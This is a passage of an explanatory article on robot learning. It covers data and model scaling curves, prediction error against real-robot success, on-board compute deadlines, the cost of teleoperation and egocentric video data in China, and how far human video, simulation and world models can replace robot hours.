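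The record of self-driving cars is therefore a poor guide to how soon robots will be useful in warehouses and factories, where they can already work despite a few failures an hour. It is a better guide for humanoids in homes, which will work near children, stairs and hot stoves. A car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over, but a humanoid that stops moving in the wrong position may fall on someone.

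## How much performance rises with more robot data and larger models

How quickly robots become useful depends partly on how much each extra hour of data improves them. The usual scaling law for this is

$$L(D) = E + B D^{-\alpha}$$

As before, $L$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of data and $E$ is the floor that no amount of data removes. $B$ sets the size of the rest of the error, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly that part shrinks as data grows. If the floor is zero, cutting the error tenfold takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is 100 times if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 2,150 times if it is 0.3.

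A floor on the error makes little difference at first but a lot later. Suppose the error starts at 1.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Halving the error takes four times the data with no floor and about five times with a floor of 0.1. Cutting it to 0.2 takes 25 times the data with no floor and 81 times with the floor. With the floor, no amount of data will get the error below 0.1. A company that has measured only the early part of its curve can easily miss the floor.

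### What happened when companies added data

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports some of the clearest results on physical robots. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers, but ran its scaling tests on only about 20,000 of them because its computing budget was limited. It trained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of these hours, then gave every copy the same further training, mostly on robot data. The robots had to do four chores, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag, in unfamiliar places. The success rate was 26% without the recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000.

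A curve with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor fits the last three results almost exactly. Unfortunately, so does a curve with a steeper exponent of 0.43 and a floor of 10%:

| Hours of recordings | Measured failure rate | Curve with no floor | Curve with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100,000 | – | 15% | 17% |
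| 1 million | – | 8% | 13% |
| 43 million | – | 2.5% | 10.5% |

Even at 100,000 hours of data, the two curves differ by only about two percentage points, and it would take thousands of trials to tell which is right. At 43 million hours, which Generalist would need more than 80 years to collect at its November 2025 pace, one curve predicts a failure rate of 1 in 40 and the other 1 in 10. Xiaomi is right that performance shows no sign of saturation, but the early part of a curve that levels off at a high failure rate would look the same.

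In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Robbyant also found no levelling off. They trained their model, LingBot-VLA, on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine kinds of two-armed robot, and success on 25 tasks rose throughout that range. But across 100 tasks and four kinds of robot, the full model succeeded only 17% of the time, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time. In simulation, LingBot-VLA succeeded on 87% to 89% of attempts, so simulated scores can greatly overstate how well a model works on real robots. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that LingBot-VLA's successor was trained on about 60,000 hours of data.

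Generalist had far more data than either company, but its scaling law describes prediction error rather than success rate. It trained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of its 270,000 hours of broad data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell on all 16 as the amount of broad data increased. In blind comparisons on physical robots, more broad data also raised the success rate when each copy had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. But the best results, up to 99%, came from combining all the broad data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Broad data therefore reduced the need for task-specific data but didn't eliminate it, and Generalist reduced that need further with GEN-1.

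In the most detailed study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. Error fell predictably as computation grew, but a formula in which it levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one in which it keeps falling toward zero. The researchers suggest that error may level off because the dataset was too small or too repetitive, because the models received too little of what the car's sensors detected, or because traffic is inherently unpredictable.

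This unpredictability puts a floor under prediction error, but it doesn't necessarily limit how often a robot or car succeeds. Nobody can know which way a pedestrian will turn, but a car can still drive safely by leaving room for either direction. Likewise, no model can perfectly predict a demonstrator's movements, because people don't fold a shirt the same way twice, but a robot can still fold the shirt well in its own way. Generalist's formula has no floor, which is unlikely to be right for prediction error however good the robots become.

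The shape of the curve can also change as models grow. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several formulas to the errors of world models of different sizes. A formula whose exponent varies with computation predicted the errors of larger models two to three times as accurately as the standard one. This is another reason to distrust forecasts far beyond the measured range, including those in the bottom rows of the table above.

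The companies that publish these curves also sell robots, models or rides, and they choose which tasks to report. Wu and colleagues released their model and test data, so others can check the results. A broader analysis, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), combined results from 327 papers and found that performance improved as a power law with data, model size and computation, and faster than on language tasks. But it predates all of these datasets, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that controlled studies of scaling in robotics are still rare.

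### Better predictions don't always make better robots

Researchers like to measure prediction error because they can calculate it from recordings without using a robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared prediction error with success in 930 physical trials. The trials tested four kinds of policy, trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well.

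Comparing different kinds of policy by their prediction errors was misleading. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in almost all the failures the arm never moved. Its training data included the idle moments before each demonstrator began, so it may have learned that an arm at rest usually stays at rest. In a paired comparison, removing those moments from the training data raised the success rate from 5% to 49%, an improvement that the prediction errors did not indicate. Recordings of people can't reveal this kind of failure because the person always starts moving eventually.

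Cowling studied one task on one arm, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. *IronMind* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that the carmaker XPENG trained on 250 to 10,000 hours of egocentric video and robot data. Prediction error fell steadily over the whole range. But on six difficult tasks with physical robots, the success rate never exceeded 11.7% with 5,000 hours or less, then reached 55% with 10,000. Someone who stopped at 5,000 hours and looked only at success rates would have seen little benefit from the data.

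Steady progress can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. If a robot has to get ten steps right and each works 80% of the time, it finishes the task 11% of the time. At 94% per step, it finishes 54% of the time. This may not fully explain XPENG's result, but it is a good reason not to read too much into a flat stretch or a sudden rise. How XPENG described the robot's movements also mattered. With the same 10,000 hours of data, success was only 27% when it described them relative to the robot's torso instead of its camera.

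The best evidence for trusting prediction error comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues used their models to drive simulated cars through 30-second scenes. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as a power law, much as prediction error did. Their models shared one simple design and differed mainly in scale, whereas Cowling's worst mismatches were between designs. Prediction error may therefore be a reasonable guide for a company scaling up one design but a poor guide for choosing between designs. Because the failures also include runs where the car drove too timidly, we can't tell from the curve how quickly crashes become rarer.

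### More hours or more variety

In an influential 2024 study of variety in robot data, Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 physical trials. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarizes the results. Success in new places with new objects followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place stopped helping after about 50. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

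Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar plateau when a robot learned to fold clothes (*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*). Success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, and was 82% with 160. They think the remaining failures came from situations missing from the demonstrations, so they began training on corrections to the robot's own attempts. Three rounds of corrections raised another version of the model from 58% success to 93%, a sixfold cut in failures.

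In *MolmoB0T* (2026), performance at picking up objects kept improving as the number of simulated demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000 across the same 5,000 environments. This can be consistent with the plateau Lin and colleagues found at 50 demonstrations per environment, because even the largest *MolmoB0T* dataset had only ten per environment.

Only some kinds of variety in robot data improve performance. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that adding tasks was more useful than adding demonstrations of each task, but that skills could transfer to a new robot without data from many kinds of robot. Using many operators could even hurt, because people work at different speeds and so give the policy conflicting examples. Similarly, when Generalist combined two kinds of data from one supplier, the resulting model had a higher prediction error than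 models trained on either kind alone.

So a company may be able to keep improving its robots without doubling its data if it can work out which kind of variety that data lacks.

### Rare failures and tight fits

None of these curves extends to the later steps in Karpathy's march of nines, such as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and the tests are too small to measure such gains. Wu and colleagues ran 15 trials of each task on each robot, and a robot that fails almost one time in five could still succeed in all 15.

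Even if Xiaomi's curve continued with no floor, getting from 75% to 99.9% with more recordings alone would take about 100 million times as much data. That is 2 trillion hours, or about 250 hours for every person on Earth. At the highest success rates, how well corrections and practice work matters more than the slope of the broad scaling curve.

The exponent also depends on how much precision the task requires. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole and varied the gap around the peg. They measured failure rates because they had found that prediction error wasn't a reliable guide to them.

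| Gap around the peg | Exponent $\alpha$ | Extra data for a tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 25 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 53 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

According to the fitted formula, the data needed grows without limit as the gap approaches 2.35 mm. Each data point comes from a single training run, so the numbers are rough, but the same pattern appeared when the robot stacked thin blocks or rolled a ball to a target. A wrist camera and better demonstrations each lowered the limit, letting the robot learn tighter fits.

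This supports part of Brooks's argument about touch, because more recordings from the same sensors can't add information that those sensors miss. A company could collect a million hours of data before discovering that it needed a different sensor.

### What larger models add

Adding data only helps if the model is large enough to learn from it. Generalist found that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. The company calls this early plateau ossification. Researchers had seen it in language models before, but only in ones about a hundred times smaller.

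Xiaomi tested three model sizes, each trained on the same 20,000 hours of data. Success was 61% with 2 billion parameters, 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck because model size affected prediction error less than data did, but the success rates suggest that size mattered about as much. Roughly quadrupling the model's size added 18 points, or about nine per doubling, while increasing the data eightfold from 2,500 hours added 22, or about seven per doubling. That difference isn't meaningful with only four tasks, but there is little sign here that larger models have stopped helping.

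In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to the same small network for producing movements. They trained only that network, always on the same robot data. In one set of simulated tasks, the largest model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task than a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50 (88% against 86%). When a physical robot had to plug in a phone charger, the largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the small model in 4. The two had similar prediction errors, which is one more reason not to rely on that measure.

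So model size and robot data can partly substitute for each other. π0.5, a much smaller model that had already learned from a lot of robot data, succeeded in 8 of the 10 charger trials. With 50 demonstrations per task in the simulated test, a 32-billion-parameter model matched the largest one.

Size may not be the cause of the improvement. In simulated kitchens, models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters all scored about the same. Only the 552-billion-parameter model did clearly better, and it came from a different developer, DeepSeek, so other differences may explain its higher score.

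Apple's AMP1 improved greatly when it ran on a newer general-purpose model, with no new robot data, and other results show the same trend. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) places 44 policies on a single scale using results from four simulated benchmarks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked 39th, and five months later GPT-6 Astra ranked sixth using the same control software. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, the hardest of the four benchmarks, compared with 42% for the best policy trained on robot data. Language-model agents did worse on precise and long tasks than their overall ability would suggest.

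Yang and colleagues estimate that, across robot policies as a whole, the odds of success on a given task double every 8.5 months on average. They also estimate that the best policy has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as it did before. Some of this improvement comes from more data, but new methods and better general-purpose models clearly contribute. Scaling curves that hold the method fixed therefore tend to underestimate how fast robots improve, at least in simulation.

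Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that, for a given amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Their largest model had only 118 million parameters. They suspect that driving needs more examples because unusual situations are rare in the data. The driving models also had an easier task than a vision-language model, because they received a list of cars, lanes and traffic lights instead of raw camera images. With ten times as much training computation, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and needs about 2.8 times as many examples, so Waymo still has reason to increase both.

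### The control deadline

A robot needs new commands many times a second, while a chatbot can take a minute to answer. If the model responds late, the robot acts on outdated information about its surroundings, and *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) reports that this makes it fail more often. Responding in time is harder when the computer has to fit inside the robot and run on its battery.

*Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) says robots need at least 10 to 20 updates a second to work safely in changing surroundings, and argues that general-purpose robots will need models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. Today's robot computers are far too slow to run models of that size at that rate. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), Nvidia's Jetson Thor can run π0, a model with a few billion parameters, 19 times a second. The delay grows in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger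 would run about twice a second.

A model's speed depends on its design as well as its size. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) describes a small policy that ran more slowly than π0 because it refined each prediction in 100 steps instead of four. ScaleVLA's model, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, had 276 times as many parameters as the smallest model but less than twice the delay, at 216 milliseconds. It needed four H200 chips, which are made for data centres and together can draw nearly 3 kilowatts, and that may be acceptable beside a factory workbench but not inside a humanoid.

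Most developers get around the deadline by predicting movements in chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains how a robot can carry out one chunk while its computer works on the next. If the model takes $\delta$ seconds and the robot needs a command every $\Delta t$ seconds, the computer has to start on the next chunk about $\delta / \Delta t$ commands before the robot switches to it. In the charger test, ScaleVLA took 384 milliseconds including communication. At 50 commands a second, a robot would carry out 19 commands from the current chunk before the next one was ready.

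Chunking slows a robot's reactions, which *FASTER* (2026) says earlier work on chunking often overlooked. Suppose a robot starts a new chunk every half second and its model takes 0.2 seconds to plan each one. If a cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may not respond for 0.7 seconds, because the next picture comes half a second later and the model then needs 0.2 seconds to plan. The new chunk may also not follow smoothly from the old one, because the model planned it before the robot finished moving.

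Delay may not matter much for slow work. ScaleVLA had the longest delay of the three policies in the charger test but finished fastest, because it wasted less time lining up the plug. Delay matters more for a car, which travels almost 11 metres in 384 milliseconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

Developers can also divide the work between a large, slow model and a fast one, as Waymo does. On the clothes-folding robot that Xu and colleagues built, the main policy runs 10 times a second, the robot sends joint commands 30 times a second, and a simple controller adjusts the motion 1,000 times a second. The drawback is that the fast system has to handle whatever happens between the slow model's updates without help. It also gets only a summary of what the slow model has computed, and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" leaves out most of what matters for the grip.

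A third approach, called distillation, is to train a large model in a data centre and then train a small one to copy its outputs, so that the robot runs only the small model. This works best when the robot needs just part of what the large model can do, such as a single warehouse job. For a general-purpose robot, Generalist's finding that 1-billion-parameter models stop improving suggests that a small copy might lose a lot of the large model's ability. It would most likely lose the ability to handle rare situations, since they make up so little of the training data. The company must also pay for the large model to produce the examples, and retrain and retest the small one after each major upgrade.

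Small policies can be fast. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs 32 times a second on a gaming graphics card and uses less than a gigabyte of its memory. Developers who need a larger model can run it on a remote server, as most of Physical Intelligence's early customers do. The robot then doesn't have to carry the hardware, but the network adds delay, and the robot needs a safe way to stop if the connection fails.

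## What training data costs and whether human recordings and simulation can replace robot hours

An hour of teleoperation costs several times as much as an hour of someone working with a camera on their head. If robots learn nearly as much from an hour of the camera footage, spending more money and recruiting more people could mostly solve the shortage Goldberg described. If they don't, data can only grow as fast as the number of robots available to record it.

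### What each method records

Teleoperation records the robot's camera images, joint positions and commands, so engineers don't have to translate the data to fit the robot. But it captures skilled movement badly, because the sense of touch is missing and because delays and blocked views make operators' movements slower and less fluid, according to Generalist. Even large companies have only modest amounts of this data. GR00T 2, the robot model that Nvidia released in November 2026, used 23,500 hours of it, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu.

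Wearable recording devices let people work closer to their normal speed. Generalist's data collectors wear pincers that record images and small hand movements, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The pincers resemble a robot's gripper, so a robot can copy most of what the pincers do, but the recordings leave out how the robot's own joints and motors behave. Generalist's *Towards machines with a thousand hands* reports that the company has tried about 9,000 variations of grippers and tools.

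Egocentric video lets people use their bare hands, but software then has to work out where each finger went. For *EgoDex* (2025), Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple avoided this by filming 829 hours with a headset that tracks every finger joint. Older video collections lack this tracking. Even tracked video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing, and fingers often disappear behind the object they hold.

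Most online video has these problems too, and a worse camera angle. Goldberg counts 35,000 years of video on YouTube, or about 307 million hours, but few of those hours show hands at work up close. Software can estimate the missing movements, but developers often still need robot data for the task they care about.

Physics simulation records every position and force exactly, but in a simplified world. World models can produce realistic images of new situations, but the physics in them may be wrong.

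### What a usable hour costs

Most of the published prices come from China. In the Huxiu investigation *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, 易 (2026) found that teleoperation data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour ($70 to $140), and data recorded without a robot for 100 to 300 yuan ($14 to $43). The figures come from a reporter's enquiries, not official statistics.

Wages are a small part of the price of training data. One garment factory pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while they sew. People who film their own housework earn about 20 yuan an hour, according to Scroll.in. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* gives the same rate for people using handheld grippers. *What a robot hour actually costs* estimates that teleoperators cost 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift.

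Much of the rest pays for equipment, preparing the data and hours that buyers reject. If $r$ is the cost of recording an hour, $s$ the share of hours that the buyer accepts and $c$ the cost of preparing an accepted hour, then the cost per usable hour is

$$p = \frac{r}{s} + c$$

For teleoperation, $s$ has a large effect because $r$ includes the robot. No Chinese company filing gives the number of usable hours a robot and its operator produce in a day. For video, $c$ can matter more. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 to prepare for training. The total, 600 to 800 yuan, is as much as teleoperation costs.

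The lower prices that 易 found probably apply to general footage with lighter labelling, so egocentric video is much cheaper than teleoperation only if software can do most of the labelling. Video-analysis companies are competing for this work. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American robot-data company asked Twelve Labs to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. But an Nvidia product director told Shao (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026) that people still need to check the labels when hands move subtly or objects are partly hidden.

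Teleoperation may also get cheaper. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted more than 70 robot training centres operating by the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction. RFID World, which reports the count, also cites a brokerage estimate that a large centre can produce a usable hour of data for about 275 yuan, while an hour from a small trial can cost over 1,000.

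One of the biggest data-collection centres, in Beijing, has over 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. It is aiming for a million hours, which would take five and a half years if each robot produced four usable hours a day, 300 days a year. Expanding also takes skilled staff. One company told the Fujian government (2026) that every robot collecting data continuously needs about three people to label data, improve algorithms and maintain equipment.

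| Source | What is missing | Price per usable hour | Largest known collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Natural speed, usually touch | 500–1,000 yuan | Tens of thousands of hours |
| Wearable capture | The robot's own joints and motors | 100–300 yuan | Over 500,000 hours (Generalist) |
| Egocentric video | Force, touch and hidden fingers | 100–300 yuan, or 600–800 with costly preparation | About 1 million hours at each of several companies |
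| Online video | Three-dimensional movement, force, often the hands | Nearly free to watch, but no reliable price for labelling | About 307 million hours on YouTube, mostly irrelevant |
| Physics simulation | Accurate friction and soft materials | Computing, plus the work of building scenes | No fixed limit |
| World models | Reliable physics | Computing, plus the data to train the model | No fixed limit |

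The million-hour collections are recent. Nvidia has one and released 100,000 hours of it in November, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). Maniformer, a subsidiary of AgiBot, says it has collected over a million hours without using robots. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) describes a separate 100,000 hours released by the simulation company Lightwheel. By comparison, DROID and Open X-Embodiment, two of the main open robot datasets, together held about 5,000 hours in September 2025, according to *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* (Levin, 2025).

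### The 100,000-year gap, recalculated

Goldberg's 100,000 years equals 876 million hours. Generalist's half a million hours is about 57 years of data, so the target is still about 1,750 times larger. Closing a gap of that size takes

$$\log_2(1{,}750) \approx 10.8 \text{ doublings}$$

Generalist's training data grew from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months, a rate of doubling every 5.6 months. At that pace it would reach 876 million hours in about five years, in spring 2031.

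This is a very optimistic reading of two data points, since a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced almost the same growth. *Towards machines with a thousand hands*, which Generalist published after GEN-1, still puts the total at more than half a million hours.

The rest of the industry is now a better guide. In April 2026 the Chinese retailer JD.com announced a two-year plan to record 10 million hours of people working, with up to 600,000 participants. The San Francisco startup Memories.ai says it recorded over a million hours in the first month of testing its platform for paid contributors.

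| Pace of collection | Time to collect 876 million hours |
|---|---|
| Generalist in November 2025: 10,000 hours a week | 1,700 years |
| JD.com's plan: 5 million hours a year | 175 years |
| Video sent to Twelve Labs by one customer: 7.3 million hours a year | 120 years |
| Memories.ai's first month, if sustained: 12 million hours a year | 73 years |
| Half a million hours, doubling every 5.6 months | 5 years |

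At these rates, and with no overlap in their footage, JD.com, Memories.ai and the Twelve Labs customer would together need 36 years. If their combined pace doubled every year, they would need just over five. So the five-year estimate is possible only if growth continues for years after collection has become a large industry, and if video counts as much as robot data.

At current prices, the missing hours would cost:

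| Type of data | Price per hour | Cost of 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded without a robot | 100–300 yuan | $13–38 billion |
| Video with costly preparation | 600–800 yuan | $75–100 billion |
| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan | $63–125 billion |

The lowest figure is about what investors put into humanoids in 2026. The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities forecasts that the market for this data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174 billion in 2030, according to 易. The 2030 amount would buy all 876 million hours in one year at just under 200 yuan each. But the forecast assumes an enormous rise in demand, which could also push prices up.

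These totals exclude the cost of training models on the data, and of recording it again if robots get new hands or sensors. They also assume that someone can supply the hours. At 1,200 usable hours per robot each year, 876 million hours of teleoperation would occupy 730,000 robots for a year. China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. Recording the same hours without robots would take about 440,000 people working full time for a year, fewer than JD.com hopes to recruit. The shortage is therefore much easier to end if robots can learn mostly from recordings of people.

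### Robots that learn from human video

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) used three stages to train a policy for robot hands with 22 movable joints. The first stage used 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each human hand and converted them into joint angles for the robot's hand. The second stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, in which people and the robot did the same 344 kinds of tabletop task with the same camera set-up. In the third stage, the policy trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

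To measure the effect of the video, they skipped the middle stage and varied the amount of video between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The average task score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Prediction error followed a straight line against the logarithm of the data:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

Zheng and colleagues describe $D$ as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours. The formula gives sensible values if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. The rounded coefficients make that figure very uncertain, but the curve has to flatten at some point, and companies with a million hours may already have enough data to see it flatten.

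The matched data had a large effect for its size. Zheng and colleagues gave the robot a single demonstration of folding a shirt, along with 100 human demonstrations. After all the earlier training, it succeeded 88% of the time, but it failed if they left out either the video or the matched data. It succeeded 55% of the time at unscrewing bottle caps. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cautions that the method relied on this careful matching and on a robot hand that moves much like a human one. Human video also raised the success rate of a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands by over 30 percentage points on two tasks, but that robot still needed some data of its own.

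In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) started with π0.5, which had already learned from a lot of robot data, and added only 14 hours of human video. The video showed things missing from the robot data, such as an unfamiliar home or sorting eggs by colour.

| Test | Robot data only | With human video |
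|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

They then repeated the tests with versions of the model trained on less varied robot data. The human video did not improve the versions trained with none of this data or only a quarter of its variety. It led to substantial improvement at three quarters of the variety, and more when the robot data included other kinds of robots.

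The result partly contradicts the view of Levine, a co-author of the paper, that stronger models keep substitute data separate from robot data. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data became more alike as its training became more varied. But the result also supports Levine's view that companies need a large stock of robot data first.

Zheng and colleagues didn't need such a stock, perhaps because they had about 1,500 times as much human video. Both teams still needed some robot data. Human video was nearly as useful as data from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but on clearing a table, the robot scored 25% with human video and 65% with robot data. Data from a different robot also helped less than data from the target robot, so part of the problem is that the data comes from a different body, whether human or robot.

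A test across several laboratories found that the gains from human recordings are fairly general but not guaranteed. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues) assembled 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people and tested some of this data on three robots. Adding it to 150 to 300 robot demonstrations per task improved performance by up to 30%. One robot got worse at packing groceries, possibly because its body forced it to pack differently from the people recorded.

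EgoVerse also found a need for matched data. Eight hours of varied recordings helped little on their own, and so did recordings of people working in the robot's own setting. Combining two hours of each helped, and performance kept rising as the varied part grew to eight hours. The team included two companies that sell data, but the researchers repeated the tests in separate laboratories and published the failure as well as the gains.

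*HumanScale* (2026) goes further and argues that egocentric video can be better than robot data for the broad stage of training. This is plausible where robot data is repetitive, and GEN-1 did well without any robot data in that stage. But the evidence so far comes mostly from tabletop tasks. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea that such data can produce robots that work anywhere is "just very unproven".

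### Why simulation works better for walking than for gripping

Walking is easier to simulate accurately because it depends mostly on the robot's own body. Engineers know its weight and dimensions, and its feet touch a hard floor in a few places. Friction only has to be high enough to stop the feet from slipping, so a careful step that needs a friction coefficient of 0.2 also works on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. Engineers can also randomly vary the friction, weights and pushes during training so that the policy learns to cope with all of them.

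Gripping depends on the exact value. To lift an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between finger and object. A 300-gram cup needs 2.9 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5 and 4.9 newtons if it is 0.3. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 3.5 newtons would therefore drop the more slippery cup. Random variation during training would teach it to press harder, but then it might crush a paper cup. A person feels the cup start to slip and tightens their grip, which a robot can only do with suitable sensors.

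Soft objects are even harder to simulate because cloth and cables can bend in countless ways. Errors also accumulate, so if the simulated cup turns slightly differently in the gripper than the real one would, every later step starts from the wrong position.

RFID World reports that performance drops by about 35% on average when policies move from simulation to a physical robot, and by more for precise gripping, but it doesn't name the trials. Skills practised in the simulations that coding agents built also transferred unevenly. A single average is not much use because the drop depends on the task and on whether engineers corrected the simulator with physical measurements.

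Companies have begun to use simulation commercially to train robots that handle easily simulated objects. The Shanghai government's *Galbot banks on Sim2Real for expansion* (2025) reports that the humanoid maker Galbot trains mainly in simulation, adds very little real-world data, and had robots working in over ten Beijing pharmacies. Medicine boxes are mostly rigid and light, so they are easier to simulate than laundry. Nvidia is trying to extend simulation training to harder jobs, including aligning gears and connecting cables (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026).

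Running a simulation is very cheap once the scene works. An hour on a Chinese AI chip costs 1.3 to 2.3 yuan after subsidies, according to *What a robot hour actually costs*, and one chip can usually simulate many robots at once. Making the scene accurate enough is the expensive part, and someone has to redo it for each new material or type of contact.

### World models as training data

With world models, engineers don't have to build each scene by hand. In one method, they train a model to generate video, use it to make clips of a robot doing a new task, and use a second model to estimate the robot's movements in each clip. The robot's policy then trains on the clips and the estimated movements. Nvidia used this method for GR00T N1, an earlier version of its robot model, according to *HubEgo-100K*.

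Generated video can cheaply add new rooms, objects and lighting to the training data. It is less likely to teach a robot how hard to press, because the video the generator learned from doesn't show force. A generated hand can also appear to hold a cup in a way that would fail in reality, and the policy would learn that grip.

GR00T 2 uses the idea differently. It is what Nvidia calls a world action model, which predicts both the robot's next movements and what the cameras will see next. In simplified form, training such a model minimizes

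$$L = L_{\text{images}} + m\,L_{\text{movements}}$$

where $m$ is 1 for recordings with movement labels and 0 for the rest. Ordinary video can therefore still teach the model how objects behave, even if nobody knows exactly how the hands moved.

Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 403,000 hours of egocentric video and 10,000 hours from handheld grippers, as well as its 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled comparison on 72 physical tasks, average progress rose from 50% without the egocentric video to 70% with all of it. That is a modest gain for so much video. The model trained without the video had probably already learned a lot from the other data, leaving less for the video to add.

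The results on new tasks are better evidence that human recordings can replace robot data. On 50 tasks that the robot had never done, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record. A robot also learned from human demonstrations alone to fit and wet filter paper in a laboratory funnel, and succeeded 65% of the time. Huxiu notes that each robot still needs some general movement data first so that the model can adapt to the robot's body.

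Teleoperation made up about 5% of GR00T 2's recorded hours. If that share were enough at any scale, a dataset of 876 million hours would need about 47 million hours of teleoperation, which would cost $3 billion to $7 billion. Nobody has shown that the share can stay fixed, but it might fall, because a robot's body doesn't become more complicated as it learns more tasks.

### Which hours are worth buying

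Total recording hours overstate how much usable data companies have. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept 66% of the DROID robot dataset, or 230 hours, after removing failed attempts, recordings without movement and recordings without proper labels. Companies that pay for recordings also reject some of them. When Yi (易), a contributor to Maniformer's platform, filmed half an hour of wiping tables and other chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

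Even the accepted hours may add little information. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one video 100,000 times would produce 100,000 hours with hardly any more information. Recordings from a garment factory full of cameras are repetitive too, though less so. Robot makers told Yicai Global that the quality of purchased data is inconsistent, and one chief executive said that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops.

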